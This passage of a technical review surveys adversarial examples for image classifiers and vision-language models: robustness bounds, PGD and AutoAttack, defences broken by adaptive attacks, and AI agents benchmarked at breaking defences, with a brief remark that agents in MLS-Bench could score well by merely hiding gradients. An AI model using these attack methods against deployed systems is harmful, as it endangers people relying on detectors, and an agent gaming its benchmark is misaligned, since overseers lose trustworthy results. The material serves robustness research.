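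For a detector that recognizes points on the inner sphere with recall r, Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest miss is at most about Φ⁻¹(r)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for a recall of 99 percent, and still only 0.23 if the detector misses one point in ten million. The limit is small because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. The misses are farthest from the other points when they all sit in one cap around a pole, and even then the cap reaches almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and measured distances close to this limit.

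The limit does not apply to a classifier with perfect recall, and a simpler network whose form suited the task achieved perfect recall with the same training. When that network was trained on only a million points, it did have adversarial examples, although it still made no errors in 20 million tests. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) examines other limits that apply even to a perfect classifier and depend on how far apart the classes are.

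Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their theorem about spheres applies directly to real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1 percent of the images and lies 6.59 away on average. The nearest errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7 percent error rate were 1.3 away. Errors on digits could therefore be about five times farther away at a similar error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical cases by itself, and suggests that robust classifiers may exist but be hard to find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that this is true for the spheres by constructing a robust classifier where common training methods fail.

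Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument from spheres to the cube of all images with values between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an error, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density, relative to images spread evenly over the cube. If a class fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is 99.97 percent. Real classes are far more concentrated. If each of an image's 3,072 values stayed within half of its range, and the class filled that smaller region evenly, U would be 2 to the power 3,072. The formula would then give no guarantee until ε passed 18, while the usual budget is 0.5. The same formula applies under L∞, but at 8/255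 it gives a negative number even when U is 1. The theorem proves that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some conceivable classes, but it does not prove this for photographs at the usual budgets.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of values alone matters, by replacing each pixel of a digit with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks were easier to fool on the enlarged digits. But Shafahi and colleagues proved that the L2 distance needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles when the image's width doubles, as does the L2 size of the image, and networks trained on adversarial examples followed this rule. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the difference more to the variety of the images than to their dimension. *The Role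 of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments in which adversarial examples became easier to construct as the input dimension grew, even in networks built for robustness. These experiments and the theorem can both hold, because the experiments used trained networks and the theorem concerns the best possible classifier.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned the chosen class with 90 percent confidence. They repeated this many times and counted the dimensions over which the resulting images spread, using the formula for effective support with variances in place of pixel changes. The count was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for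 an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the region that a network labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, most images should lie near it. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust.

This correlation fits the geometric explanation but does not show that fewer dimensions cause robustness. The accompanying calculation, which models the region as an ellipsoid, also predicts much larger perturbations than real attacks need. For an almost full-dimensional region, it gives an average squared distance of about 50 from a random point, or an L2 distance of about 7, which is 14 times the usual perturbation budget.

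### Predictive features that people do not use

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that several kinds of convolutional network have adversarial examples even when their weights are random and they have never seen any data. For trained networks, however, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to non-robust features in the data, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. For example, a tumour detector might rely partly on a faint texture that accompanies tumours in its training scans. An attacker who erases the texture leaves the tumour as visible as before but removes much of the detector's evidence.

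In their best-known experiment, they perturbed each training image until a trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained only on this collection learned to classify ordinary photographs correctly. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the wrong classes were random, so only the perturbations carried information about the labels. In the other, the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong class, and the new network still learned the non-robust features.

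A second network learned something from the perturbations in this experiment that holds for real photographs, so they can't have been noise that happened to fool one network. The experiment also suggests that perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. It does not show that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Adversarial examples for untrained networks must be of this kind, because those networks have learned no features.

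### Interference between stored features

Since 2025, two groups have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer of 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles. It can hold more features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

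aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

Interference is the sum of the small effects that other active features have on a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 200 features each overlap with "tumour" by −0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 lowers the reading for "tumour" by 1. This is the same arithmetic as for the linear detector, applied to features inside the network.

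Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks with an artificial task whose true answer they could recompute after any change. When the networks had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes, gradient attacks closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions score about 0). When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The overlaps also determined how often attacks transferred to another network. The rate was 5 percent when the networks had arranged their features differently, and 98 percent when correlations in the data had forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

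The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects, meaning its push towards classes other than the original and the wrong answer. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional final layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The effect is therefore clearest in a network too inaccurate to be practical, since the two-dimensional network classified only 59 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89 percent for the other. The effect can also appear without a narrow layer. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as they increased weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

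In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could show only that robust versions had less superposition by an indirect measure. Testing their claim would require changing superposition in a real network and seeing whether robustness changes, which they had no way to do. They interpret the relabelling experiment as showing that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, so another network can learn from them.

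### Accuracy against robustness

If fragile patterns help a detector on ordinary inputs, removing them should reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reported this conflict between robustness and accuracy in 2018. A constructed example shows how it can arise. Suppose a detector can use one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which correctly indicates whether the target is present 95 percent of the time. It can also use 3,072 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.054 when the target is present and −0.054 when it is absent. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum has the correct sign 99.9 percent of the time.

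An attacker who can move every value by 0.108 can change the sign of the weak features' averages but can barely move the strong feature. A detector that adds up the weak features has a recall of 99.9 percent without the attack and 0.1 percent under it. A detector that uses only the strong feature has 95 percent recall in both cases. The conflict between recall without the attack and recall under it disappears if the strong feature is always right, and nearly disappears if the attacker can move each value by only 0.01.

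Training for robustness often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but not always. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples, its error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. In the theorems of Gilmer and others, robustness depends on having fewer errors. Ford and colleagues point out that this can be true even if robustness training lowers accuracy, because present classifiers may be far from the limits that the theorems set.

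### The difficulty of attacking and defending

Even where a robust detector exists, finding it may be computationally harder than attacking an ordinary one. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the two tasks for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker must determine whether some input within the budget changes the output, while the defender must determine whether some setting of the network's weights keeps the output the same for every input within the budget.

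The attacker's question, whether a successful attack exists, is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed attack, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The defender's question, whether some setting of the weights resists every attack, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single image. Checking one proposed setting means ruling out every possible attack, which is also a hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are strictly harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it.

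Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason new attacks so often break published defences. The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses networks that encode logical formulas and may not resemble any that training produces. It also applies only to robustness built in during training. If a defence instead checks each input as it arrives by running an exact attack on it, the attacker has the harder problem. Running the defence is NP-hard, while defeating it with a perturbation larger than the one it checks for is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

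### The distance for an actual trained model

None of these theories gives the minimum distance for a particular image and a particular trained network. The linear formula assumes that the gradient stays constant up to the threshold, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it does not. The geometric bounds require the exact distribution of real images, which Shafahi and colleagues say is impossible to know. They also apply to a random image, so a given scan may be much closer to a miss or much farther from one. For small networks, the distance can be calculated exactly, and Marro and Lombardi found that the best result from seven ordinary attacks overestimated it by only 2 to 5 percent on average. The exact problem is NP-hard, so such comparisons are infeasible for many larger networks. For those networks, a successful attack shows that the minimum distance is no greater than the perturbation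 it used, but a failed attack does not establish a lower limit.

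## Attack experiments on image classifiers

Researchers attack a trained network in one of two ways. They limit the size of the perturbation and search for the one that causes the largest error, or they search for the smallest perturbation that causes any error. Many designers of defences took failed searches as evidence of robustness, but other researchers later broke dozens of those defences.

### Searching within a fixed budget

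With a fixed budget, the attacker solves

maximise J(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

while keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. J is the measure of error from the gradient-sign formula, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a detector with a single score, an attacker who wants a miss can simply minimise g(x + δ).

The gradient-sign method takes one step of size ε and stops, although the gradient of a trained network changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, as the procedure of Biggio and colleagues did, and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an L∞ budget, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the step as

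xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

Here α is the step size, and if a pixel value ends up more than ε from its original, Proj resets it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.50, the budget ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. Three upward steps take the value to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so Proj resets it to 0.53. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down, which is a correction a single-step attack cannot make. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and testers often run it several times because each run can get stuck at a different local optimum.

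### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The other search solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ y

where y is the true class. The predicted class changes abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. An attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 replaces the condition with a penalty and maximises J(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖. If λ is too large, the perturbation stays small but the network still gives the right answer. If λ is too small, the network errs but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack tries different values of λ, halving the range each time, and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. Newer attacks adjust the budget as they go. Scionis and colleagues adapted PGD in this way. Their version shrinks the permitted size whenever the current image fools the network and enlarges it when the image does not.

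Neither problem has an exact formula for a trained network, so the perturbation size that a search finds is only an upper limit on the minimum distance, and a search can fail even when a suitable perturbation exists. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting papers, reports tests with an L∞ budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace an image with any other image. Accuracy under attack should then be zero, but one repeated-step attack left a network with 16 percent accuracy, entirely because the search failed.

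### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Plotted against the budget, it gives the robustness curve:

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs whose minimum distance is greater than ε

An input that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has a minimum distance of zero, so the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls from there. For example, if five images have minimum L∞ distances of 0, 0.002, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the ordinary accuracy is 80 percent, and robust accuracy is 40 percent at 4/255 (0.016) and 20 percent at 8/255 (0.031). Recall under attack is calculated the same way, but only over inputs that contain the thing to be detected.

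Testers don't know the true minimum distances, so they use the sizes of the perturbations their attacks find. If the best attack on the fourth image finds only a perturbation of 0.04, the measured robust accuracy at 8/255 is 40 percent instead of 20. The measured curve is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any error within the budget, is a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under attack is therefore never lower than certified accuracy.

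### Defences that hid their gradients

A defence that makes the gradient useless can score well against gradient attacks without increasing the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, and seven of them hid their gradients.

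Some of the seven defences put the image through a filter that was meant to remove the perturbation but had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the whole defence forwards as normal, then computed the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. This gradient was inaccurate, but it was good enough over many steps because such filters alter an image only slightly. Other defences changed each image at random, so the gradient was different every time, and the attack averaged it over many random draws. A third group ran the image through a long loop of calculations in which the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by rewriting the problem in terms of a variable that avoided the loop.

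The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent within the designers' chosen budgets. The seventh defence kept 55 percent accuracy, although Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect attack would reduce it to zero. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. One kept 47 percent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15 percent at about half that budget.

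Athalye and colleagues also list checks for whether an attack is working properly. A one-step attack should not find more errors than a repeated-step attack, and an attacker without access to the model should not find more than one who has it. Random guessing within the budget should not find errors that the gradient search missed. A much larger budget should produce more errors, and an unlimited budget should produce errors on every image. If any check fails, the attack is probably at fault, so the test provides little evidence about the defence.

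By 2020, nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, in most cases reducing its accuracy to that of a comparable model without the defence. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that did not reliably track errors, so even a perfect search could have failed to find one.

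One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the k largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient does not show an attacker how to alter the image. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using black-box attacks when the output behaves this way, because they need no gradient. In a 2020 version of the RobustBench ranking, the defence has a robust accuracy of 18.5 percent.

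The same pattern appears in more recent work. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a defence whose error measure J has so many small peaks and dips that ordinary gradient search gets stuck. Two existing tests for hidden gradients, including a simple plot of J around an image, would have revealed the problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by a single independent researcher, relays two findings from 2025. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some training settings, and defences that clean images with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) collapse once the attacker computes their gradients correctly.

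### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many overestimates of robustness to PGD. Its users have to choose a step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Its usual measure of error, −log p, can also fail on a confident network, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1 and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero. A designer can raise the confidence without changing any decision, as with the linear detector whose weights were multiplied by ten. In one published network, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little success. When Croce and Hein divided the network's raw scores by a constant, which leaves its answers unchanged, the same attack worked much better.

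Their solution, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no adjustment by the user. Two are versions of PGD that begin with steps of 2ε. At set points in the run, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a measure that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

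−(z_y − the highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the measure, because the factor cancels. A detector with only two outputs has no third score, so a tester would need a different measure. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for a small perturbation that crosses the boundary between classes, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and sends the model up to 5,000 altered images.

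The choice of step rule and error measure considerably affects measured robust accuracy. Over 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8 percent under the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy, and 48.5 percent under the new version with the scale-free measure and the same number of steps. Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

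In the 2020 version of the RobustBench ranking, four proposed defences, two of them from major conferences, had a robust accuracy below 2 percent under AutoAttack. RobustBench's organisers argue that a standard test can estimate robustness accurately as long as the ranking accepts only certain kinds of model. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Both positions can hold for ordinary networks trained on attacked images, whose gradients are usually informative, but they conflict over unusual defences, where the evidence supports Tramèr and colleagues. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, present it as a minimum test that every new defence should pass. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models.

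### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, θ, to minimise the average error on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises the average of the worst error within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(x + δ; θ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network to find altered images that approximately maximize the loss. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies those images correctly. If PGD takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

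Adversarial training is the main empirical defence that has survived repeated attacks. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it hides gradients, and their attacks did not contradict the claims made for it. They measured 47 percent accuracy under attack for the method of Madry and colleagues. The 2020 RobustBench ranking lists 44 percent at almost the same perturbation budget, a small drop compared with the collapse of the other defences.

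The attack used in training has to be strong. Several of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied added another component to adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the added component weakened the attack that produced the training images. Training with one-step attacks takes much less computation but can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist one-step attacks but remains vulnerable to attacks with repeated steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it completed four runs without failing and reached 50.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A training method with repeated steps still did better, but it took several times as much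 computation.

### Current robust accuracy and its cost

In the 2020 RobustBench ranking, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78 percent of test images correctly, but none under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The best defended model in that ranking classified 65.87 percent correctly under the same attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest figure had risen to 75.28 percent by July 2026, for a 2024 model with 93.6 percent accuracy on unaltered images. The attack still makes this model misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. Some of those errors may be unavoidable if the altered images no longer clearly show their original class, which only people can judge.

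Bunzel collected RobustBench results for 186 defended models and compared their ordinary accuracy with that of undefended ones. The last two columns of the table give the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Average loss against the best ordinary model | Average loss against the same or a similar design |
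|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into a hundred classes instead of ten. The best defended model on CIFAR-100 loses 40 percent of its correct answers under attack, twice the proportion on CIFAR-10. High robust accuracy on ten easily distinguished classes is therefore a poor guide to performance on a harder task.

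Comparing defended models with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, since the best model often has a better design or more training data. Comparing each defended model with an ordinary one of the same design is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches use a related network because no ordinary accuracy was available for the exact one. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the average loss on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while the two CIFAR-10 figures rose slightly. Bunzel also took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, whose models were trained under different conditions. Even so, nearly every defended model was less accurate than its match, and the two largest exceptions were ahead by only about 0.4 points.

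Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can multiply an accurate classifier's errors. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 5 in 1,000 unattacked images, while the most robust one misclassifies 64. Deploying the robust model therefore means accepting almost 13 times as many everyday errors in exchange for fewer errors under attack. For a detector, whether that exchange is worthwhile would depend on how many of the extra errors were false negatives.

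### Measuring the whole curve

All these robust accuracies were measured at one perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues measured whole robustness curves for 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model. They covered all four norms, including L0, for which AutoAttack has no standard version.

Scionis and colleagues ran seven attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, and recorded the smallest that any of them found for each image. The curve drawn from these sizes, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of robustness that the seven attacks can produce together. Running every attack at full length takes many queries (forward or backward passes through the network), so a selection program built combinations that use fewer. At each step, it added the attack, or the longer run of an attack, that moved the measured curve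 furthest towards the frontier per additional query. The program used 17 of the models to build combinations of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, which the researchers then tested on the other 13 models.

They scored each attack by area:

score = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A is the area under the attack's measured curve, A* is the area under the frontier, and A₀ is the area if the attack never succeeded. A score of 1 means the attack matches the frontier at every budget. The table shows on how many of the 13 models the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack.

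| Norm | On the whole curve | At the usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy indicates a stronger attack. AutoAttack's weakest results came under L2 on ImageNet, where it left one model with a robust accuracy of 20.3 percent at a budget of 3.0, compared with 15.5 percent for the new combination. At the usual L∞ budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and used at most about 6,700 queries, so the field's standard test is still effective. AutoAttack was designed for comparisons at a single budget, which therefore favour it. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its full curve by joining ten measured points with straight lines, which favours the new combinations when whole curves are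 compared. Under L∞, the average scores differ by about 0.003, which may be within the error of that reconstruction.

Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the perturbation budget varied, and under L∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model led another by 71.1 to 58.9 percent, but at larger budgets the order reversed. Some of this movement is expected, because a budget of zero ranks models by ordinary accuracy, which tends to be lower in more robust models. Under L∞, only one pair changed places beyond the usual budget.

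To rank models without choosing a perturbation budget, Scionis and colleagues divided the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The next table gives this ratio as a percentage for the top CIFAR-10 model in each norm, then for the model that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms at once.

| Norm used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
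|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| L2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| L∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The model trained against L∞ keeps 67 percent of its answers at the usual L∞ budget, but only 8 percent at the usual L1 budget. The first figure alone would greatly overstate how well it handles a few large changes. Training against several norms gives more even results but a lower best score. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the norm.

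To save computing time, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. This works because more queries can only lower a measured curve. The rule shows which model would score higher in the full test, but not which is more robust, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve too. Scionis and colleagues also warn that their collection of attacks cannot fairly assess defences that hide gradients, because all the attacks rely on them.

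### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in sentences, which makes an error harder to define. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tests four openly available models by asking each to describe an altered image in one sentence. Another language model then judges the description. An untargeted attack succeeds if the description is judged to differ in meaning from the description of the original image, and a targeted attack succeeds if it fits a chosen second image. Success rates therefore depend partly on the judge, and they are not comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An untargeted attack can also succeed when the description still mentions the object to be detected.

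The best-known commercial models are vulnerable to black-box attacks. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The altered images also caused errors in the ordinary browser versions of such models. These examples were selected, so they show that the errors occur but not how often.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The larger budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet, and people judged about 30 percent of the images altered at that budget to be perturbed. In one case OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step and can enlarge parts of a picture, marked the altered area as uncertain and inspected it, but its final answer was still close to what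 the attacker wanted. The attacks worked best when the target picture showed one clear object near the centre, so success rates on such pictures probably overstate the danger for cluttered scenes.

Adversarial training is possible for these models too. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) applies it during instruction tuning of LLaVA, an open model, using three attack steps at a budget of 4/255. But larger models need more computation to train this way, and protection against one kind of perturbation carries over poorly to others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence for deployed systems of this kind combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale.

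### AI agents that test defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can carry them out. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language models the description and code of a defence and asked for images that defeat it. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87 percent of the defences written as teaching exercises, but only 37 percent of those taken from real research code. Success on the exercises did not reliably predict success on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 percent of the exercises and 13 percent of the defences from research code, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent and 30 percent.

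The test contains 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. To find the implementations, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 suitable defences with public code, and got the code from 46 papers to run. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Researchers had already published attacks on some of the 46, and a model might have seen those attacks in training, but giving the agent the published attack did not improve its results much. Some implementations may also have been weaker than the originals, so a successful attack does not conclusively refute the original paper.

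Agents from 2025 broke more than a third of the real defences without help, which weakens the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Later models are likely to do better. Surviving these attacks does not show that the other 63 percent are robust, because a failed attack by an agent is no more informative than any other failed attack.

The choice of attack matters just as much when an agent runs the test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) has agents audit medical models. Its main gradient-based check is the one-step gradient-sign method, although its review of earlier work describes attacks with repeated steps as substantially stronger. A medical model could pass that check and still fail against ordinary PGD. *MLS-Bench* (2026) has agents write a better adversarial training procedure. They can change the training code but not the attacks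 that measure the result, so a procedure that only hides gradients from those attacks could earn a high score, as the defences of 2018 did.

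## Experiments that count missed detections

Robust accuracy gives every error the same weight, so when the target is rare, a detector can lose most of its detections while its robust accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a tumour detector reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. It finds 45 of the tumours and raises 19 false alarms, so it classifies 976 scans correctly, an accuracy of 97.6 percent. An attacker then alters only the scans with tumours and causes the detector to miss 30 of the 45 it had found. Accuracy falls to 94.6 percent, but recall falls from 90 to 30 percent.

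An accuracy of 94.6 percent means 54 errors, which is compatible with any recall. Recall would be 100 percent if all 54 errors were false alarms, and zero if 50 were misses. Testing on equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans makes the damage more visible, because accuracy is then the average of recall and the share of healthy scans that the detector correctly labels healthy. In this example, accuracy would fall from 94 to 64 percent. Readers would still need a separate count to tell misses from false alarms.

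### Recall under attack at a fixed threshold

For a detector with score g and threshold t, recall under attack and the false-alarm rate are

recall(ε, t) = the share of positive inputs for which g(x + δ) ≥ t for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

false-alarm rate(t) = the share of negative inputs for which g(x) ≥ t

The second formula contains no δ because an attacker who wants misses has no reason to alter healthy scans. A tester who attacks both classes and reports a single combined figure mixes misses with false alarms that this attacker would never cause. As with robust accuracy, the measured recall is an upper bound on the true recall.

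The threshold has to stay where the designers set it before the attack. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, follows an earlier practice of choosing the threshold that best separates the real and generated images in the test set itself. Under attack, this practice would adjust the threshold to fit the altered images. A deployed detector could not make that adjustment, because it has no information about which images an attacker has changed.

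The test also needs negative inputs. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, reports recall, precision and the false-positive rate at every budget. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is always 100 percent in a test set made up only of attacks, so a detector that flags everything would look perfectly robust.

### The ROC curve and the price of a lower threshold

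A hospital that fears an attack can lower the detector's threshold and accept more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. We can draw one for the tumour detector by assuming that the scores of healthy scans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that tumour scores follow the same curve centred on 3.34, and that the attack lowers every tumour's score by 1.81. Real scores rarely fit such simple curves, but these values reproduce the figures above at a threshold of 2.05.

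| Threshold | Healthy scans flagged, of 950 | Recall without attack | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 19 | 90% | 30% |
| 1.53 | 60 | 96% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 150 | 99% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 382 | 99.9% | 90% |

Restoring recall to 90 percent under attack takes 382 false alarms instead of 19, so the detector would flag 40 percent of healthy patients.

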